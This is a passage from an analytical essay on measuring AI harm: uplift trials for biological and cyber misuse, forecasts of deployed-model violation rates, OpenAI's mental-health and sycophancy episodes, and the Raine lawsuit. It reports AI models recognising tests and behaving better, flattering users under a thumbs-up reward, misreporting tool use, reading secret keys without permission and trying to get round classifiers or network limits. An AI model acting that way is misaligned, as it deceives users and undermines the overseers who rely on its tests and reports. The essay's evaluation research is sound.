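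The ratios are higher for newer models, but the tasks, participants and marking schemes also changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.1 in its own trial and 1.5, which was not significant, when Anthropic retested it alongside Opus 4. Since one model's ratio differed by 0.6 between trials, a rise from 2.1 to 2.5 is weak evidence of progress.

A plan can earn twice as many marks as another and still contain an error that makes it fail, so doubling scores does not necessarily double the number of successful attacks.

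#### Cybersecurity

There is less evidence from human participants in cybersecurity. In a trial that Vaccaro and colleagues list, Meta had 62 staff volunteers attempt a hacking challenge and found no significant uplift from its model. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 people who used AI in a live 24-hour contest, but did not randomly assign anyone to work without it. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares one novice who used AI tools with people who had attempted a national hacking challenge, so it can't separate the effect of the tools from the novice's talent.

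The contest organisers also ran AI agents on the same challenges with no human participant. This comparison matters more as agents improve, because an attacker who can hand the whole job to an agent doesn't need to understand the answer or have the skill to use it. A trial that measures only how much novices learn from a chatbot would miss this kind of help.

### Why the laboratory results were weaker

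The models in the laboratory trial did not mainly lack knowledge. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But experts write such questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice in the laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer.

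Hong and colleagues' records show some of these difficulties. When participants had to choose DNA fragments and chemicals, the models often suggested wrong ones. Participants who could use models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct at about the same rate as the other group's. Four in ten never uploaded an image to a model, though those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

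In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models also often did worse than the models alone, so people lost some of the available help even without laboratory work. On one long virology problem, models gave no measurable uplift (53.4% with them and 58.2% without). Both groups received the key scientific paper for that problem, so part of the benefit elsewhere may have come from models helping people find the right source. This explanation is uncertain because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

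Manual skill may become less of a barrier. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological work, leading models matched or exceeded human experts on tasks that combined biology and software. An older OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. Someone with access to such a robot would need less practice than Hong and colleagues' participants, but would still have to obtain the equipment and materials.

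### Whether refusals stopped anyone

Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards on, and 89.6% of the participants who used models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The participants answered biology test questions, many of which a student or researcher could also ask, and models may have refused some requests even if participants didn't mention a difficulty. Still, a refusal test with openly malicious prompts would not have predicted how easily these novices got help. Dangerous projects also include many questions that look harmless on their own.

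Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers often deter misuse better than refusals, because users recognise a refusal and look for help elsewhere. Giving such answers would be a dangerous policy for a public chatbot, because a doctor or safety officer with the same question would get the false answer too. A refusal test might also count that false answer as a success.

Neither this study nor the laboratory trial compared people who used the same model with and without safeguards. A trial could do so by giving one group ordinary tools, a second group the model with safeguards, and a third group the model without them. The difference between the last two groups would show how much the safeguards reduced people's ability to do harm. Adding a matched set of legitimate tasks would show how much the safeguards hindered honest users.

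Long projects also require a different kind of refusal test. People with access to models in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 over the 37 sessions that participants typically attended. One wrong answer or one refusal among hundreds may do little to stop a determined person. But a developer that monitors whole accounts gets hundreds of chances to notice what somebody is doing. The share of single prompts that a model refuses doesn't measure whether refusals would stop a project or whether the developer would notice it.

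### Uplift as a safety measure

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a core measure of AI safety should be uplift, which here means an increase in the harm that people can do with a model's help. Toxicity and refusal tests instead measure whether a model produces bad text. They recommend that uplift trials compare people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Including the model alone shows whether people contributed anything or just copied its answers.

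They also propose giving priority to avoiding missed effects over avoiding false alarms, the reverse of usual statistical practice, because missing a dangerous model is worse. Researchers should decide in advance what size of effect would be worrying, such as a ratio of 5, and recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it. By that standard, the laboratory trial is more informative than its low completion rates suggest, because the interval for its main outcome ends at 2.62, which excludes a fivefold uplift. A 95% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would require about 530 people per group.

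Many trials are much smaller. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial, and that trial had groups of eight to ten people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot, rejects the pursuit of statistical power and argues that researchers should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing for a yes-or-no result. Such descriptions help explain why participants fail, but a developer deciding whether to release a model still needs some idea of the size of the effect.

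Even large trials can give misleading results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for these evaluations, warns that people in the comparison group may see AI answers in search results or use a chatbot after hours, which would hide some of the uplift. Participants may also be less motivated than real attackers. An average over novices can also miss a few talented people, or experts in a neighbouring field who use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, a possibility that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) raises.

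Researchers can't ethically test people on harmful tasks, so they have to use harmless substitutes, as Hong and colleagues did. The uplift they measure is therefore another proxy. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that uplift on a substitute predicts uplift on other tasks, but they set two different standards for it. In the main text they suggest that the prediction should explain at least 25% of the variation, while in the appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. Nobody can check whether uplift on a safe task predicts uplift on building a real weapon.

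These experiments don't necessarily cost more than benchmarks. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR, puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Time and staff are harder to find than money. The trial occupied four people for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

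The co-author proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks for releases in between. This could work if a company can strengthen its safeguards after a bad result, but not for models that anyone can download, since the company can't recall the copies. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores, with trials as spot checks. But their review has uplift ratios from only five trials on different tasks, far too few to predict uplift reliably.

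Uplift isn't proportional to harm either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement rather than an observation, but it makes sense because an attacker also needs materials, money and the will to act.

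### When the same failure rate means more harm

A failure by a model that gives useless advice does little damage, while the same failure by a capable model could give somebody an ability they didn't have. In the exposure formula, a more capable model raises the chance that someone can use a violating answer and lowers the share of harm that would have happened anyway. Here is an invented comparison of two generations of a model:

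| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate, with one attempt each | 10% | 2% |
| Users who get help | 100 | 20 |
| Added chance of success for each | 0.1 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Expected additional successes | 0.1 | 2 |

The newer model's failure rate is one-fifth of the older model's, but its expected harm is twenty times as high. For expected harm to stay the same, the newer model's failure rate would have to be 0.1%. So even if a lower failure rate always means less expected harm within one generation of models, it can come with more expected harm in the next.

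The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Gray Swan's failure rate for chemical misuse is about four times as high for Gemini 4 Neon as for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Gemini would be four times as dangerous only if the two models' answers were equally useful to an attacker. If GPT-6.2 Astra's answers were more than about four times as useful, it would be the more dangerous model.

Models have become much more capable since the summer of 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was among the best available. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still placed the model below its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background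 make a known weapon. On its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, released in November, Anthropic warns that models of this class are advanced enough in biology and cybersecurity for people to misuse them in attacks.

Other developers' models have improved too. On one biology test in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), every model in the comparison scored above the human-expert reference.

These judgements do not measure what novices can do in a laboratory. MCNAIR's outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1 objects that the decision depends heavily on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The true uplift could be larger or smaller than Anthropic thinks, and the most direct way to find out would be to repeat the laboratory trial with 2026 models. Until then, it would be a mistake to treat the 2025 result as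 evidence that failures by current models are harmless.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as an earlier Fable model. Even if those safeguards miss the same share of dangerous requests as before, a newer and probably more capable model will answer the requests they miss.

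## Observation of deployed systems

After releasing a model, a developer can sample real conversations and have a judge model count the violating answers per 100,000. This rate reflects how often people send each kind of request, so it comes close to measuring exposure directly. But nobody randomly assigns people to the old or the new model, so a change in the rate after a release may have causes other than the new model, such as new users or a news event that changes what people ask.

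### Replaying conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked whether OpenAI's tests predict how often a model misbehaves after release. They compared the company's ordinary tests with their own method, deployment simulation. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A judge model (GPT-5 Thinking) then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour was the forecast. After the release, the same judge graded a sample of the new model's real replies.

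The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between August 2025 and March 2026, which gives three model changes to predict. The researchers made the first two forecasts retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they filed a forecast before the release, revised it afterwards because they had improved the simulation, and only then looked at the real rates.

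### Whether difficult prompts predicted the direction

OpenAI's ordinary tests in this comparison use difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The company publishes the results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Nine categories of disallowed content have both a test result and a real-world rate, giving 27 cases across the three model changes.

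In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of these 13 cases (54%), and the simulation did so in 12 (92%). Over all 27 cases, the difficult prompts gave the correct direction 16 times and the simulation 20 times.

There are only thirteen cases, and the gap between the two methods comes from five of them. Three are about extremism, where the difficult prompts produced no failures from any of the models and so predicted no change. The other two are about help with violent wrongdoing. Without the extremism cases, the difficult prompts would score 7 out of 10 and the simulation 9. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the difficult prompts did slightly better than the simulation (9 against 8). The study is a good reason not to rely on such tests to predict the direction of change, but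 it doesn't establish that they are no better than chance.

The change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is the most useful for the question of halving, because the test results improved in eight of the nine categories:

| Category | Failures on difficult prompts | Change | Violations per 100,000 real answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% to 0.9% | −90% | 9.4 to 7.2 | −23% |
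| Hate | 15.9% to 2.1% | −87% | 38.0 to 17.8 | −53% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% to 7.7% | −53% | 23.6 to 13.2 | −44% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% to 2.1% | −49% | 19.7 to 24.9 | +26% |
| Sexual content | 6.6% to 3.9% | −41% | 53.0 to 88.7 | +67% |
| Graphic violence | 14.5% to 9.1% | −37% | 11.3 to 11.4 | +1% |
| Harassment | 29.4% to 19.0% | −35% | 70.4 to 56.0 | −20% |
| Self-harm | 7.2% to 4.7% | −35% | 5.5 to 5.0 | −9% |
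| Extremism | 0% to 0% | none | 2.0 to 0.8 | −60% |

Failures on violent wrongdoing halved in the test while the real rate rose by a quarter. The two numbers came closest to changing in proportion for non-violent wrongdoing. In all five categories where both numbers fell, the real rate fell by a smaller percentage than the test result. Some of the changes in the real rates are probably noise. If the judge graded one answer per conversation, violating answers on self-harm fell from about 11 to about 10.

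The rate in real use also depends on what people ask for, which a test can't be expected to predict. Williams and colleagues found that in the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also updated its system prompts during those weeks. But changing requests probably don't explain most of the tests' wrong predictions, because the simulation also used old requests and still got the direction right in 12 of the 13 larger changes.

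Written summaries of test results can also hide real changes. OpenAI described GPT-5.4 as generally on par with GPT-5.2 on the difficult prompts, with significant improvements on self-harm and non-violent wrongdoing. But failures on the hate test had risen from 2.1% to 5.7%. The rate of hateful answers in real use also rose after the release, roughly doubling from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000.

### Predicting the rates themselves

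The simulation's forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates across 60 pairs (20 categories for each of three releases). Williams and colleagues calculated this on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 1 to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 100.

The correlation is weak evidence that the method can predict change, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the real rates ranged from about 2 per 100,000 answers, for remarks that the conversation might be a test, to 322 for fabricated facts. Anyone who knows the usual order of the categories can therefore predict rates that correlate highly with the real ones. The simulation's correlation, calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4, is about 0.88, and repeating the rates of GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87.

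The researchers also compared the forecasting methods by the probability each assigned to the actual counts. The simulation did better than repeating the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but it was not significantly better overall (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Repeating the previous rate therefore works well until rates change, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

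Difficult prompts gave weaker forecasts. Williams and colleagues converted test results into rates using a separate relation for each category, fitted to the three earlier models. No single conversion would have worked, because GPT-5.4's failure rate on the difficult prompts was about 60 times its real rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times for graphic violence. The simulation was more accurate than these converted results in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The conversion's largest proportional errors were in the two categories where GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test. It forecast 0.1 violations per 100,000 answers for extremism, where the real rate was 4.6, and 0.7 for non-violent wrongdoing, where the real rate was 11.4.

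The p-value needs some caution because Williams and colleagues found an error in how they had converted the difficult-prompt results after seeing the real rates. They don't call the corrected result confirmatory. With the forecasts they filed before the release, p was 0.13.

The simulation's own largest error was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations and compared the results with its original responses. They traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated software and ChatGPT's, and estimate that without these differences the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

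Across models, the forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, so it is hard to tell from a single forecast whether a rate will halve or stay the same. Comparing two simulations should be more accurate, because some of the errors cancel.

#### Public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. It correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower real rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

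Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the errors from using public data were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about what a tool returned. People rarely used chatbots for such work when WildChat's creators collected the data.

They also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and ranked the models by how often a judge model found a problem. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the rank correlation was 0.97. The two sets of prompts had almost nothing in common, so this agreement gives some support to artificial tests. It is less clear what both rankings measure. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores may largely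 reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the rare dangerous behaviour it is designed to detect. The judge was an OpenAI model and could have favoured OpenAI's models.

### Why difficult prompts mispredict

Testers build a set of difficult prompts from the mistakes of existing models, but a new model may make different mistakes. Suppose that in a million conversations the old model gives 100 violating answers to role-play requests and 20 to requests disguised as homework, so the testers collect mostly role-play prompts. In the same number of conversations, the new model gives 50 violating answers to role-play requests and 90 to requests disguised as homework. Failures on the test roughly halve, but the total number of violating answers rises from 120 to 140.

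OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that older models were expected to do badly on its jailbreak tests because attackers had designed the prompts to break them. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had not used to train the new model, which is a partial remedy.

A fixed set of prompts can also miss the requests that matter, as the extremism prompts did. It leaves out the ordinary conversations in which most users spend their time, where a model may misbehave in ways nobody has thought to test.

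Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. In tests of whether the model would scheme or cheat, its private reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. The rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

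This can't directly explain the 54%, though. The tests that GPT-5.2 easily recognised were coding tasks, maths questions and staged opportunities to misbehave, often with obvious signs such as an exam format. The difficult prompts come from real conversations, and Williams and colleagues don't report how often the model recognised those as tests.

Simulation may also be losing some of its advantage. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases. The rate was 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The last comparison is uncertain because, as OpenAI points out, the original work came from a mix of models.

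#### What difficult prompts are for

Developers need tests with difficult prompts as well as forecasts, because these tests are designed to find rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including it. Testers who write prompts for that failure might find it in an afternoon. Difficult prompts also help developers compare models, since a difference between two models is easier to measure when they fail on 10% of prompts than when they fail on 0.01%. But OpenAI repeatedly warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent ordinary traffic.

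#### Graded answers are not harm

Even a perfect forecast in this study would predict only how a judge model rates the answers. The same judge grades the simulated and the real replies, so the forecast will still look accurate if the judge makes the same mistake in both, such as overlooking dangerous medical advice in polite prose. The sample also leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which people may choose for their most sensitive questions.

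Schultzberg's test of whether an eval can replace a trial requires knowing the effects of many past updates on the real outcome. Williams and colleagues studied three updates without random assignment. They used a second proxy in place of the outcome and did not follow the users.

### Conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how common such conversations are:

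| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. With 800 million weekly users, the percentages in the table amount to about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Some people belong to more than one group.

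These figures estimate how many people show certain signs, and the chatbot didn't necessarily cause those signs. Small detection errors can also change the estimates a lot. Suppose 500 messages in a million show suicidal thoughts, and a detector catches 450 of them but also flags 0.05% of the other messages. It will produce about 500 false alarms and put the total at about 950, nearly twice the true number. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss more people in danger, and it warns that its estimates may change materially.

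#### Offline tests and production

OpenAI reported the update's results on offline tests and how much it reduced unwanted responses in real use. An unwanted response is one that doesn't fully comply with the company's guidelines.

| Topic | Failures on the offline test | Fall | Fall in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
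| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests correctly predicted the direction of change on all three topics and came close to its size for suicide and self-harm. They overestimated the improvement on the other two. For psychosis and mania, about a third of the failures remained in production, compared with about a tenth in the test.

The close match on suicide may be partly luck, because it depends on the choice of test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes two other tests of the same update, in which failures fell by 47% on conversations about intent to self-harm and by 44% on requests for self-harm instructions.

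Offline scores and production measurements agreed fairly closely in at least one other case. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 64% lower than GPT-4o on an offline test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In production, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

Clinicians found a more modest improvement from the October update. In difficult conversations, they counted 39% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o on mental health, 52% fewer on suicide and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table, which use the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so whether a response is good or bad is partly a matter of opinion.

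It is hard to credit the new model with the whole reduction because several things changed at once. OpenAI also added crisis hotlines, reminders to take a break, and a system that sends sensitive conversations to safer models. It attributes the fall in bad responses about suicide to both the new model and additional safeguards. The people having these conversations may have changed as well. OpenAI also trained the model on the same guidelines it used to grade the responses, so the model may have improved most in the ways the graders could see.

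OpenAI published percentage reductions but not the underlying rates of unwanted responses, so outsiders can't work out how many people the update spared from them. If one in ten responses to suicidal users had been unwanted before the update, a 65% reduction would cut such responses from 50 per million messages to about 18. If one in a hundred had been unwanted, it would cut them from 5 to about 2. Neither count would measure how many people were safer after the update.

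### Later releases

OpenAI now also tests these three topics with simulated users, whose messages change in response to what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the results for several older models, which can be set beside the real rates from Williams and colleagues' study. The comparison for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 looks bad for the tests:

| Topic | Failures with simulated users | Change | Violations per 100,000 real answers | Change |
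|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 4.7% to 1.5% | −68% | 12.6 to 32.1 | +155% |
| Mental health | 2.5% to 1.5% | −40% | 3.5 to 5.2 | +49% |
| Self-harm | 4.5% to 2.3% | −49% | 5.1 to 3.7 | −27% |

Emotional reliance failures fell by two-thirds in the test, while the real rate more than doubled. The simulation also missed this increase, with a forecast of 10.6. The two sets of figures may come from slightly different versions of the models, and the change in mental health is based on few answers, perhaps seven in the GPT-5.2 sample. People who are more attached to chatbots may also have started using the newer model. But whatever the cause, a reader who used the test results to measure exposure would have been badly wrong about emotional reliance.

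The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, show similar gaps. In tests with simulated users, the model's failure rate on mental health was 95% lower than GPT-5.5's (0.9% against 18%). Based on replayed conversations, OpenAI forecast a drop of only about 40% in real use, from roughly 0.03% of answers to 0.02%. For sexual content, failures on the difficult prompts fell slightly, from 5.6% to 5.2%, but OpenAI forecast a 40% increase in real use.

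Those are predictions and may not have come true. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A forecast is useful as evidence only if the developer keeps the method fixed long enough to test it.

OpenAI reported testing GPT-6 Astra in a simulation of its own employees' coding work. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such misbehaviour includes reading a secret access key without permission and using it. OpenAI cautions that these results are more informative about risks inside the company than about risks to the public.

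Anthropic also monitors how its models behave in internal use. It found that Claude Opus 5 tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, about the same rate as Mythos 5. This rate measures the model's conduct, not what happened to users. The company has started a $5 million grant programme for independent research on how AI affects people's wellbeing. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks applicants to count over-refusals as failures alongside harmful answers.

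### Views instead of removals

Social media companies have published rates from real use for longer than AI companies have. Since 2021, YouTube has reported a violative view rate, its equivalent of Meta's prevalence. Reviewers check the videos in a sample of views. In the last quarter of 2020, the rate was 0.16% to 0.18% of views. YouTube said this was more than 70% lower than three years earlier.

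The number of videos removed would be a poor substitute for measuring harm to users. A platform could remove twice as many because its detection improved or because people uploaded twice as many bad videos. Refusal counts have the same weakness, since they could rise just because a chatbot receives more bad requests.

The fall in YouTube's rate is good evidence that a smaller share of views went to videos that broke the rules, but weaker evidence about the cause. YouTube credited its investment in machine learning, but its rules, its audience and the mix of videos also changed over those years. The rate also doesn't measure the total number of views or the severity of each violation.

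### Toxic comments and Wikipedia editors

*Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Ivan Smirnov, Camelia Oprea and Markus Strohmaier, 2023) goes beyond these rates by examining what people did after they received a toxic comment. The study used Perspective API to identify toxic comments among 57 million comments on the personal discussion pages of 8.5 million editors, in six languages, and compared editors' activity before and after receiving one.

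Wikipedia editors who received a comment that Perspective scored as toxic were less active afterwards, by the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 active days each in the short term, and were more likely to leave the site altogether. Perspective's definition of toxicity includes driving people out of a discussion, so this finding supports toxicity scores in a way that agreement with raters can't.

The comments may not have caused the withdrawal. Editors often receive insults during a dispute, for example after someone has deleted their work, and the dispute alone could make them give up. Some may have been blocked from editing for breaking Wikipedia's rules. Comparing them with editors who received ordinary comments removes some of these differences, but not the ones that attract abuse. The result also covers only whether an editor received a toxic comment, so it doesn't show whether editors who receive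 half as many lose half as many days.

Even if the comments caused the effect, its size may be different for chatbots. A comment on an editor's own page is addressed to that person, like a chatbot's reply, so it is a closer parallel than a rude post in a social media feed. But the comment comes from another volunteer, whom the editor may have to deal with again, and people may find an insult from a machine easier to ignore.

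## Incidents, lawsuits and surveys of users

A single well-documented case can disprove the claim that a perfect score on self-harm tests means a chatbot is harmless. If a user died, for example, someone would have to establish both that the chatbot had passed every test and that it contributed to the death. The chatbot's contribution is usually harder to establish, because a person in crisis tends to have other troubles too.

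Individual cases can disprove the claim that a good score means no harm at all, but few people believe that claim. Cases can't show whether halving a failure rate halves harm, because that requires the rate of harm before and after, and even a large number of cases doesn't give a rate without knowing the number of users. Twenty deaths among a thousand users would be a catastrophe, but twenty among a billion might be fewer than would have happened without the chatbot.

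Cases also come to light selectively. Suppose a chatbot talks 300 people out of suicide in one year and contributes to 20 deaths. Some of the 20 families may sue, while the 300 will probably never appear in any record. Cases are therefore more useful for learning how a particular safeguard or test failed than for estimating a chatbot's overall effect on users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

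On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had run its usual checks beforehand:

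| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage, for a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions of how the model behaves | Some thought the behaviour felt slightly off |
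| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | No separate result published |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead with the release because the test results were good, even though a few testers were uneasy. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's early explanation describes a fairly clear example of Goodhart's law. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. The update also included several other changes. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

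The A/B test didn't help because the outcomes it measured were also proxies. Random assignment can show that a new version causes more people to press thumbs up, but not that those people are better off, since someone may well press thumbs up when a model praises their bad idea.

A toxicity score would probably have missed the problem too, since flattery is polite. A refusal rate on dangerous requests would probably also have missed it, because a request for reassurance about a quarrel isn't one a model should refuse.

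OpenAI watched early usage for two days, changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's use at 500 million people a week at the time, so many people could have encountered the new behaviour within days. The episode is strong evidence that a release can pass its tests with a serious fault. It is weak evidence about the damage, because neither of the company's accounts estimates how many people encountered the behaviour or says whether anyone came to harm.

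Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its release.

Other gaps took longer to close. In May 2025, OpenAI already had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. When GPT-5 came out that August, the company still had no tests for emotional reliance or mental health. OpenAI later tested the August model and found high failure rates on both topics, but it did not have those results at launch.

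### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, filed in San Francisco, alleges that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, became Adam's closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and encouraged him to hide his intentions from his family.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The company argues in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats without the necessary context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and added in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

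#### What the referrals recorded

OpenAI said in its reply to the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). According to the complaint, as reported by Fortune (2025), the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. These accounts could both be true, because Raine exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT.

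A judge model that checks only for a referral would count those 100 replies as 100 successes. That count leaves out whether the same replies also contained something dangerous, what the chatbot wrote an hour later, and whether Raine contacted anyone. OpenAI also states in its filing that Raine had told ChatGPT he repeatedly reached out to people, according to Claims Journal (2025). Someone who has already tried that probably needs a different response from someone who hasn't.

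According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. 100 referrals would be 8% of that, but the percentage has no clear meaning because one reply can use the word several times, and a referral to a suicide helpline uses it too.

OpenAI has acknowledged, in an explanation quoted by Information Age, that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but later, after many messages in a long conversation, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A test that ends after the first reply would not detect this failure.

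#### What the flags recorded

OpenAI also has software that scores messages for signs of self-harm. The complaint alleges that this software flagged 377 messages in Raine's conversations, of which 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. If the company had acted only on scores above 90%, it would have ignored 94% of the flagged messages.

According to the complaint, the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. This trend was probably more informative than any one score, but a program that scores each message separately can't detect it unless something else adds up the results. The last photograph he uploaded got a self-harm score of 0%, according to the complaint, although the earlier conversations would have made its meaning clear.

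The family's lawyers contrast this with OpenAI's documentation, which they say gives the detector an accuracy of up to 99.8%. An accuracy figure doesn't show how many people in danger a detector would find unless the reader knows which messages the developer used to measure it. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. On such a mix of messages, a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95% of the time and would miss every person in danger.

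The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation in response to the flags. A better detector would have made no difference if the systems took no action on its flags.

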